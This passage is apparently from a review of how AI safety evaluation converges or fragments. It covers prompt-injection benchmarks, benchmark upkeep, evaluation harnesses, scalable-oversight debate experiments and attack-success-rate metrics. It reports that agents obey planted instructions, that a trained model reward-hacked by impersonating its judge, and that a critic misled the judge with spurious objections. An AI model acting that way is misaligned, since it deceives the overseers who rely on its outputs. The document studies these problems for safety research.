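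The overall result also depends heavily on AgentDojo. The team calculated the AgentDojo attack success rate by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed, and correcting it would raise W to about 0.56, which is statistically significant agreement. Li, Fung and colleagues attribute the 100 per cent failure rates to capable agents following every instruction they read, including planted ones. The published results do not prove that the scores are reversed, but three leading models failed all 250 cases, which is surprising enough to justify checking. Until someone checks, the study is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict one another.

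### Why benchmarks go unmaintained or stay too long

Catalogues show little about why researchers adopt some benchmarks and neglect others. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, put this question to five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Four worked in industry at the time. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media, so the developers' answers can suggest explanations but can't show how common each one is.

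The developers often did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but said "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". This developer had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive when no feedback came. Another needed new data that were hard to obtain. Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to do so.

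The fifth updated his regularly and estimated an expiry date for each dataset. He assumed that models would soon be trained on any prompt he published and would then handle it correctly, even if they had become no safer. Several developers also mentioned saturation, but unlike the reviewers' coding rule, they meant that nearly every model scores close to the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Safety evaluators therefore have good reasons to replace even a successful benchmark, and some turnover in a catalogue is healthy.

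The developers in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' products. They used internal systems that combined red-teaming with user logs and feedback, and they continually adapted these systems. These may suit a particular product better than a public test. But if this practice is common, much of the safety evaluation that affects real decisions never appears in a catalogue, and outsiders cannot tell whether companies' methods are becoming more alike.

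Each company seems to have its own way of reporting on safety, and there is little sign that widely used models have led the others towards a common one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. The safety terms in the cards varied mainly by developer, and a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how thorough its card was. Safety sections frequently gave general warnings without describing how the model was tested.

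Some benchmarks remain in use for too long. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that a benchmark can become a standard because of its association with an influential model, as the image collection ImageNet did with the 2012 model AlexNet. After that, it is hard to change. A new version breaks the continuity of leaderboards and can invalidate a company's earlier claims, and the benchmark's creators have reputations to protect. Heavy reuse can therefore reflect habit or commercial interest as much as a judgment that the test is good.

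San Joaquin and colleagues propose retiring or updating benchmarks for reasons such as saturation, leaked data and labelling errors. They cite an analysis that found errors in 57 per cent of the questions it examined from the virology section of MMLU. They also want every reference to a benchmark to give the version number next to the name. Without version numbers, correcting a popular benchmark would make it harder to see which papers use the same test, because some would report scores on the old questions and others on the corrected ones under the same name.

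### What an evaluation harness fixes

An evaluation harness handles some of these differences automatically. It is software that runs many benchmarks on any model using one versioned procedure. Prominent examples are lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University, and Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute.

For each benchmark, a harness stores the dataset, the prompt wording, any worked examples that come before the question, and the rule for scoring the reply. A researcher names a model and a task, and the harness sends the prompts and scores the replies. Two teams that run the same version of the same task with its default settings will use the same prompts and scoring rule. The harness can also list the multiple-choice and written-answer forms of TruthfulQA as separate tasks, which prevents the confusion that arises when researchers give only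 the benchmark's name.

Shared evaluation software still leaves important choices open, including which version of a model to test. Yu and colleagues list refusal rates for 20 models, taken from HELM's public leaderboard for AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that regulations and company policies forbid. The leaderboard included four dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two oldest refused about 63 per cent of requests, the next 53 per cent and the newest 44 per cent. Two papers could therefore use the same harness, benchmark and model name and still report results almost 20 percentage points apart.

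Besides the model's name, Yu and colleagues recommend recording details such as the date of access, text-generation settings, random seeds, the exact system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and the version of any model used as a judge. A harness can log most of these automatically, but the researcher still chooses them. For open-weight models, they also recommend recording quantization, a way of compressing a model that can change its behaviour.

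Researchers also choose how much of a benchmark to run. In their comparison of rankings, Li, Fung and colleagues used 50 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. They chose the harder of its two settings because most models had scored close to zero on the easier one. These decisions were reasonable, and the paper reports them. But another team could use the same software to run all the cases in the easier setting, and both teams would say they had used InjecAgent.

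A harness doesn't determine which benchmarks people run, so two laboratories could both use Inspect and have no benchmark in common. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* credits broad evaluation software with improving standardization within particular sets of tools, but not across safety benchmarks as a whole.

### Measuring the uptake of harnesses

Downloads, citations and reported use would each give a different estimate of how widely evaluators have adopted these programs. Downloads count installations rather than users. They would also overstate the use of lm-evaluation-harness and HELM in safety research, because capability researchers use them too.

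Citation counts are also a flawed measure of software reuse, because a paper can cite software without running it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Yu and colleagues and the study of capability benchmarks described below all cite HELM, but none reports running it. Two cite it only as an example of broad evaluation, and the third also takes scores from its leaderboard. Counting citations would record three uses of HELM, and would miss a company that ran it every day but published nothing.

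Reported use, meaning the number of papers and system cards that report running a harness, along with the version and tasks, is the best of the three for studying convergence. It should be counted by research team, not by model, because one team that runs a leaderboard can score hundreds of models without anyone else adopting its software. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which brings evaluation results into a common format, could supply some of the data. It covers 35 model developers and shows how many benchmarks each has reported, and its records can include an identifier and a date for each evaluation run.

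Even an accurate count of software reuse could overstate agreement on methods. For instance, companies and contractors may adopt Inspect for convenience because government evaluators use it, without changing their views on what makes a good safety test.

### Fragmentation or a long tail?

Capability research shows that a field can have many benchmarks and still share a core set. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected benchmark results from the official reports of 117 language models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It found 416 candidate benchmarks and kept 158, mainly by excluding those reported for fewer than three models. Most of the candidates therefore belonged to a long tail of rarely reported benchmarks, although some were removed by merging different editions of the same test.

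| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a reported score (of 117) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74 (63%) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 61 (52%) |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing software | 57 (49%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 56 (48%) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 56 (48%) |

Five benchmarks have each been used to test about half of the models, but concentration statistics alone would hide this core. The published counts put the effective number of benchmarks at roughly 70 to 80, and the ten most popular account for only a little over a quarter of all reported uses, which suggests fragmentation. But the average model has scores on about 15 of the 158 benchmarks, so even a benchmark that every developer reported would account for only about 7 per cent of uses. The share of models tested on a benchmark is therefore a better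 guide to how widely it is used.

The core may reflect the habits of a few large developers, because companies choose which results to publish, and a company that reports the same list for ten models is counted ten times. The tail is also still growing. Zhu and colleagues added 16 models and 70 candidate benchmarks when they extended the data to June 2026.

We cannot apply the percentages to safety because none of the 100 highest-ranked benchmarks in the index tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Companies may report such results in separate safety documents or use internal tests that nobody else can run. The index does show that the 195 benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* are not in themselves evidence of fragmentation, since capability research has more than twice as many and still has tests that most readers of a model report would recognise.

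Safety evaluation probably has a core of this kind for jailbreaks and refusals, where AdvBench's citations are hard to explain without substantial reuse. The size of that core is uncertain because the catalogue doesn't show what share of jailbreak papers ran AdvBench or any other benchmark. The case for fragmentation is stronger in agent safety, where researchers produced 40 benchmarks in about three years. These differ in what they judge and whether they measure usefulness. But there are some signs of reuse there too. SafeAgents, one of the 40, tests groups of agents on four existing benchmarks, including AgentHarm.

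Li, Fung and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on 8 to 10 benchmarks that cover the main risks and run them alongside any new ones. This would preserve variety while giving all papers some comparable results. To find out whether such a shared set already exists, one could sample safety-evaluation papers and system cards and record which benchmarks each one used. If half of those on a given risk used the same benchmark, the length of the catalogue would matter little, but if the most popular benchmark appeared in only 5 per cent, the field would be as fragmented as its critics believe.

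## Scalable oversight: comparing debate experiments side by side

Debate experiments test a way of supervising models, not the models, so researchers can't standardize them just by running a common benchmark. They have to choose the questions, the debaters, the judge, the rules of the exchange and something to compare debate with, and any of these choices can affect whether debate seems to work. There are few enough experiments to compare the main ones side by side. They most often share a baseline and a measure of success, and researchers have criticised both.

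### How a debate experiment works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They reasoned that if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an AI system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Testing this requires questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge can't.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions. The judge saw a question and two answers, one of them correct, but could not read the story. Two debaters could read it, and each had to defend one answer. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

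The judge first gave a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the two debaters took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to continue.

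The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. A judge who continued twice and stopped with 80 per cent on the right answer would score −0.42. Continuing twice more to reach 90 per cent would raise the score to −0.35.

For comparison, the team invented consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge saw the same amount of argument per round in both setups. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF. If human raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF may teach a model only to sound right, and consultancy imitates that worst case.

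Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the team found no difference between debate and consultancy. The comparison was imperfectly controlled, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June.

### Ten studies in one table

Earlier, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two experiments with written arguments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Later researchers replaced the human debaters with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues optimized the models' arguments without retraining the models. In *Training Language Models to Win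 Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters.

More recent studies have moved away from reading comprehension. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gave some debaters a calculator. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined whether a judge's verdict after a debate would make a good training reward. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let the models cooperate instead of compete.

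The table also includes a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues and a 2025 study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, based on descriptions of both in later papers. A dash marks a choice left out of the comparison.

| Study | Questions | Judge | Debaters' advantage | Turn order | Baseline | Metric | Debaters trained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 (two papers) | QuALITY | People | More time with the text | Separate arguments, then rebuttals in the second paper | Text and quotes without arguments | Accuracy | No (people) | No gain |
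| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | QuALITY | People | Hidden text | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | Consultancy | Accuracy | No (people, GPT-4) | 84% against 74%; no difference with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY | People, models | Hidden text | Simultaneous | Consultancy | Accuracy | No | Gains for people and models |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | Maths, code, logic, images and others | Models | Stronger model, sometimes hidden text | Includes sequential | Consultancy, direct answers | Accuracy | No | Better than consultancy, mixed against direct answers |
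| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY | Model | Hidden text | – | Consultancy | Accuracy | Yes | Training raised accuracy |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | School maths (GSM8K) | Model | Stronger model, some with a calculator | Both tested | Consultancy and two others | Agent score difference | No | Debate scored highest |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025 | Controversial claims | People, models | – | – | Consultancy | Accuracy | No | Better than consultancy |
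| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claims about science and technology | People, models | Stronger model | Simultaneous | Consultancy, judges' earlier answers | Accuracy | No | People rose from 41.3% to 57.6%; models mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Code and logic puzzles | Models | Stronger model | Answer, then critic's verdict, then simultaneous | Consultancy | Macro-F1 | No | Gains in 3 of 5 model pairs |
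| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Expert-level exams | Models | Stronger model | Simultaneous | Debate | Accuracy | No | 62.1% against 49.2% for debate |

The most common choice in each column varies a good deal in popularity.

| Design choice | Most common option | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters trained? | No | 9 of 10 |
| Baseline | Consultancy | 8 of 10 |
| Metric | Judge accuracy | 8 of 10 |
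| Judge | Includes AI models | 8 of 10 |
| Debaters' advantage | Stronger model | 5 of 9 |
| Questions | QuALITY | At least 4 of 10 |
| Turn order | Simultaneous throughout | 3 of 8 |

If we count one main baseline per study, the effective number of baselines is about 1.5. The effective number of question sets is about 4.5, assuming the six studies not built around QuALITY each use a different set. Scalable oversight therefore shows the opposite pattern to the GPT-2 Small research described earlier, where interpretability researchers share the test material but disagree about the procedure and the score.

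Agreement on accuracy has weakened. All five studies from before 2025 used it, but only three of the five since then did. At least four of the early studies used QuALITY, and none of the later ones did. Four studies in each period used consultancy. These numbers are very small, and the table doesn't include every study. For instance, it leaves out Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a newer experiment, also uses consultancy as its baseline.

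The early agreement also came from a small group of researchers. Samuel Bowman of New York University helped create QuALITY and co-wrote both papers by Parrish and colleagues, the 2023 study of human debates, and the paper by Khan and colleagues. Two of the three researchers who trained debaters in 2024 had also worked on the 2023 study. Four studies that share a dataset and several co-authors are weaker evidence of a common standard than four from unconnected groups.

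Debate experiments cannot always reuse earlier questions. Debate can't help with a question that both the debater and the judge can already answer. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles after finding that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers.

### Why the design changes the finding

The studies from before 2025 used models that are long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Their designs still explain why researchers using the same stories reached opposite conclusions.

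In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw selected quotes, and some saw the quotes with an argument for each answer. The quotes improved accuracy, but the arguments didn't improve it further. The two-turn experiment gave judges five minutes and added rebuttals. With little incentive to abstain, judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for those who saw only the story and quotes. The difference wasn't significant.

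This is consistent with the 84 per cent against 74 per cent that Michael and colleagues found in 2023. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes and some access to the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge who can't read the story does better with two opposing experts than with one unreliable expert. The 2023 experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the quotes, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from argument and how much from finding the right passages.

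The same uncertainty affects all the studies with a hidden text. A judge who hasn't read the story has almost no information at first, so any genuine quote is useful, and two opposing debaters have reason to quote evidence for both sides. A judge who can see the whole problem already has the evidence and needs help evaluating it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrank when judges could see the passage. According to Carro and colleagues, the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when no text was hidden, debate had little benefit over direct answers, and sometimes did worse when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model.

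Hiding the text from the judge was not enough, however, since GPT-4's debates in 2023 were no better than its consultancies. It is not always necessary either, since Elasky and colleagues found gains on problems the judge could see in full. They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, one model proposed an answer, a copy of it acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right.

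In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher under debate than under consultancy, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no significant difference. In the three successful pairs, the critic recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts reviewed for gpt-oss models, for example, the judge had verified the solution in 67 to 82 per cent under consultancy but 16 to 31 per cent under debate.

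The explanation is plausible but rests on five pairs. The paper reports that the judge's raw ability did not predict where debate helped. In a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team says debate helps when the judge is above a certain capability level. Prompt wording matters too, since a simpler judge prompt cut one pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Carro and colleagues found a difference between human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the team arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief about the topic.

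Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the debate group, a statistically significant improvement, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent in the consultancy group. But the debate group started below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent even if everyone had switched to guessing. Its percentages correspond to 92 people, which puts the 95 per cent interval for its final accuracy at roughly 47 to 67 per cent. The final accuracies of the two groups differ by 9 points, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size. The result is encouraging for human judges, but it doesn't establish that they are more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

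Most model judges showed no comparable gain. Among judges not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models hardly changed, and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When judges were instructed to hold a belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but three other commercial models did not.

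These figures don't show that people are better judges of debate in general. The commercial models started with accuracies of 85 to 93 per cent, probably because their training data included the facts, so they had little room to improve. Models told to hold a false belief may also have been following that instruction when they ignored the debate. A fair comparison would need questions on which people and models start with about the same accuracy.

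### The case against judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight methods. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so the judge would be right just as often. Although OpenTrust involves no oversight, it would be more accurate than most oversight methods.

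They also consider consultancy too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, we learn that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. That is worth confirming, but it doesn't help anyone choose between debate and another serious proposal.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

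Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 using natural logarithms.

Under consultancy with these probabilities, a judge who picks the more likely answer will always agree with the consultant and be right half the time, no better than guessing. The positive score shows that the consultant still does slightly better by being honest, which accuracy doesn't measure. OpenTrust scores 0 because the judge believes true and false answers equally. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we call the agent, so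 the two probabilities add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39. In this kind of debate, the new metric carries the same information as the judge's own score.

The team tested this on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The published scores use twice the difference between the two probabilities instead of logarithms, so they range from −2 to 2, and the example above would score 0.4. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the rules. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

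In the best debate result, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent with no arguments. Debate therefore looks far better than consultancy but only modestly better than no arguments. If this holds elsewhere, many of the successes in the table may partly reflect the weakness of consultancy, the baseline the field has agreed on.

The experiment doesn't show whether consultancy did so badly because of the judge's questions, the consultants' instructions or both. A judge who read one argument and couldn't ask questions scored 1.23, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had to convince the judge whether or not their arguments were correct, while the models in the single-argument condition had to look for an interpretation that would make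 their answer right.

The new metric is also limited because it requires a known right answer and a model that can imitate a liar realistically when told to. If the model lied badly, the protocol would look safer than it is.

The objection to accuracy applies to Jiang and colleagues' results. Their protocol takes questions on which two strong models disagree and one of them is right. At each turn, the models look for the crux of their disagreement, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the exchange. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a debate in which neither model could change its answer.

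The debate figure is about what a judge would get by picking one of the two answers at random. The higher figure depends partly on the judge's trust in the models, because the paper's theory assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both models agree on. Accuracy then comes mainly from the models, as in OpenTrust. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine both protocols. Their study shows that cooperation can help honest models correct each other, but debate was meant for models whose honesty we can't assume.

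To make comparisons easier, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released SOlib, a Python library. A researcher writes a new protocol as a short class, and the library runs it with any choice of agent, judge and labelled questions. It could do for oversight what evaluation harnesses do for benchmarks, but there is no clear sign in later papers that other groups have adopted it. Carro and colleagues cite the paper as an example of giving debaters tools, but they report accuracy and use their own code. Elasky and colleagues instead reused debate code that Samuel Arnesen had written for an earlier project. Researchers seem to reuse code mostly for convenience, and a general library is less convenient when each team wants a different protocol.

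### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but in most experiments researchers have only prompted models that were already trained. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters, and described their study as the first to show that doing so improves judges' accuracy, but they assigned the debaters their answers. Since then, researchers have begun to train models that choose their own answers.

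In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, it wrote a solution and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, it also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

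Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy.

Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on the right answers. The improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their calculation overstates its certainty. They consider it more important that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop.

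The result also depended on length limits. In early runs without them, the critic wrote long attacks and won almost every time. The team then imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. It thinks debate training without such restrictions will probably teach the models to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver also improved in that work, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy for their model, so they had to limit its reasoning artificially. That may be right, but the projects also used different models and training methods, so we can't attribute the difference in results to any one choice.

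The similarities between the projects are a stronger sign of convergence than anything in the table. Both compared debate with a single solver and with training on the right answers. Elasky and colleagues also had one model propose an answer and another criticise it. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) did the same, and approximated training by generating many candidates and keeping the best. All four used tasks that a computer can check. A second standard design therefore seems to be replacing the one based on hidden stories, although Gould's and Wells's projects shared a co-author.

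The new design doesn't yet have a standard score. Kenton and colleagues score the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for an uninformative judge and 1 for a perfect one. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 74 of these and 20 of the 25 wrong ones scores 0.34 on the first measure and 0.60 on the second.

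| Measure | The same judge's score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.34 |

Accuracy looks good because most solutions are correct, but the judge caught only 5 of the 25 wrong ones. There are good reasons to prefer either of the other measures. Reporting the four underlying counts would let readers calculate all three.

The findings also differ on whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In Gould and colleagues' experiments, improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training both together is essential. Both findings could be correct, because selecting the best of many answers differs from training.

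### Beyond debate

Debate is only one form of scalable oversight. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. These experiments have no debaters or transcripts, so several columns of the table would be empty. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Burns and colleagues as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

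In 2025, Lang and colleagues combined the two approaches by using strong debaters' output to train the weak supervisor. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed and trained only the stronger model, so the judge had to avoid being misled by that model without any help. Both studies have a "weak supervisor", but only in the first does it learn from the system it supervises.

In another 2025 study, Engels and colleagues tried to measure different forms of oversight on one scale. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding a hidden flaw in code, and a war game. They rated the players' strength with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means roughly ten-to-one odds of winning. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest rate of successful oversight for a given gap in strength, but success fell in every game as the supervised system became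 stronger.

Most scalable oversight experiments, including those on debate, pair a weaker supervisor with a stronger system and use questions whose answers the experimenters know but the supervisor doesn't. Researchers agree much less on how to create the gap in ability or how to measure success. Engels and colleagues show that different games can be measured in the same unit, Elo, but an Elo gap is hard to convert into the accuracy figures that most debate studies report.

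### When varied designs are a strength

A defender of the current variety of designs could reply that repeating one experiment ten times would be less informative. If debate works because lies are hard to defend, it should work with different questions, judges and rules. Success across many designs would be better evidence for that theory than repeated success with short stories, because the latter might depend on some peculiarity of the stories.

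Research on how many rounds a debate needs shows that varied experimental designs can reveal what no single design would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that extra turns made no significant difference, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. But Gould and colleagues found that more rounds helped when the solver had begun to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, an extra round helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the normal one. Together, the four studies suggest that extra rounds matter mainly when a model is under pressure to fool an easily fooled judge.

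That reasoning works because all four studies tested the same prediction and varied the number of rounds while keeping other things fairly constant. Variety is much less useful when the studies test different claims. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues can't test whether lies are hard to defend, because it assumes the models are honest. The 2023 study and the one by Carro and colleagues both report that debate helped human judges, but the first measured the advantage over consultancy and the second measured the change from people's first answers.

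It also matters whether a failure could count against the theory. When debate fails, researchers can blame a weak critic, a stubborn judge, easy questions or missing word limits. Each explanation may be correct, but if researchers can use any of them after every failure, no result can refute the theory. Elasky and colleagues address this by proposing to check before a debate whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. If debate still failed when both conditions held, that would be evidence against their explanation.

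Researchers could keep their varied designs and still make their results comparable by including one common condition in each new study. This could be a fixed set of problems with a specified judge, a single critique of limited length, and a baseline in which the judge receives no arguments. It would add little to the cost of experiments that only prompt models, but more to the cost of those that train them. The common judge would have to be an open-weight model, because companies retire closed ones.

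## Audits of shared names: when the same method or metric is done differently

Nominal reuse occurs when papers use the same name for methods or metrics whose procedures differ in ways that affect the result. It can inflate any count of shared methods because the count rises whenever a name spreads, even if the procedure does not.

### A test for nominal reuse

One can test for nominal reuse by listing the choices that define a procedure and counting how many of those choices two papers have in common. For a success rate or an accuracy score, the list should include at least the unit counted, the judge, the aggregation method, the comparison condition and the model version. The table does this for two imaginary papers that both report an "attack success rate", the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that count as successful.

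| Choice | Paper A | Paper B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Prompts | Prompts | Yes |
| Judge | A language model | Two people | No |
| Aggregation | Any success in five tries | A single try | No |
| Comparison condition | Unmodified prompts | Unmodified prompts | Yes |
| Model version | June release | Not stated | Unknown |

The papers share two of the five choices, or possibly three. A count of metric names would record complete agreement.

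A low score does not prove nominal reuse, because a difference in procedure may not affect the result. Testing for an effect requires changing one choice, keeping the others fixed and comparing the results.

### Metric names in safety benchmarks

The catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* has a separate sheet that describes each benchmark's metrics, including how they are calculated and how they differ from standard definitions. An audit of this sheet found six families of metric names that are used for different procedures.

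| Family | What differs between benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The thing judged, such as a factual answer, a moderation label or obedience to a rule |
| F1 | The category to detect, the number of categories, and the unit (such as a single claim) |
| Safety score | The standard, such as leaking no forbidden information or a weighted medical score |
| Refusal or compliance | Whether refusing is the right response |
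| Attack success | Whether to count every success, count only distinct strategies, or grade severity |
| Composite score | How to weight the parts |

The audit also rates how misleading it would be to compare scores by name alone. It gives "very high" to safety scores, refusal, attack success and composite scores, and "high" to accuracy and F1. Refusal metrics deserve their rating, because a 95 per cent refusal rate is excellent on harmful requests but terrible on harmless ones. The rating for accuracy seems too severe, because "accuracy" names a formula, the number correct divided by the total, and few readers would expect to compare accuracy on trivia questions with accuracy at following rules.

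The audit also found the opposite case, in which different names describe nearly the same procedure. The benchmark NESSiE tests whether a model withholds forbidden information and provides authorised information in a matching case. It reports a safe score, a helpful score and a joint score, all from the same keyword matching, so counting names would give three metrics for one procedure. The separate names are still useful, because a model that scores 80 per cent on both the safe and helpful measures could score anything from 60 to 80 per cent on the joint measure.

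Abiodun Solanke's *AISafetyBenchExplorer* acknowledges that its audit did not count these collisions programmatically. The audit shows that they occur, but not what share of metric names they affect. Someone could make such a count from the sheet by grouping the metrics by name and checking how many pairs in each group have the same unit, judge and aggregation rule.

### One experiment, four success rates

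Attack success rates can differ greatly just because of how successes are counted. Suppose evaluators try each of 100 prompts five times, and a judge accepts 60 of the 500 replies as successes, spread over 30 prompts. A stricter judge accepts only 30 replies, spread over 18 prompts.

| Judge | Successes per attempt | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 of 500 (12%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
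| Strict | 30 of 500 (6%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

All four rates describe the same replies, yet the highest is five times the lowest. No fixed factor converts one kind of rate into the other, because the relationship depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. If the lenient judge's 60 successes had all come from 12 prompts, five from each, both of its rates would have been 12 per cent.

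Published comparisons have mixed these units. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new attack and 31 per cent for an older one. The older attack's rate came from one reply per prompt, while the new attack's came from collecting 392 replies per prompt and scoring the one that looked most successful. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new attack is better.

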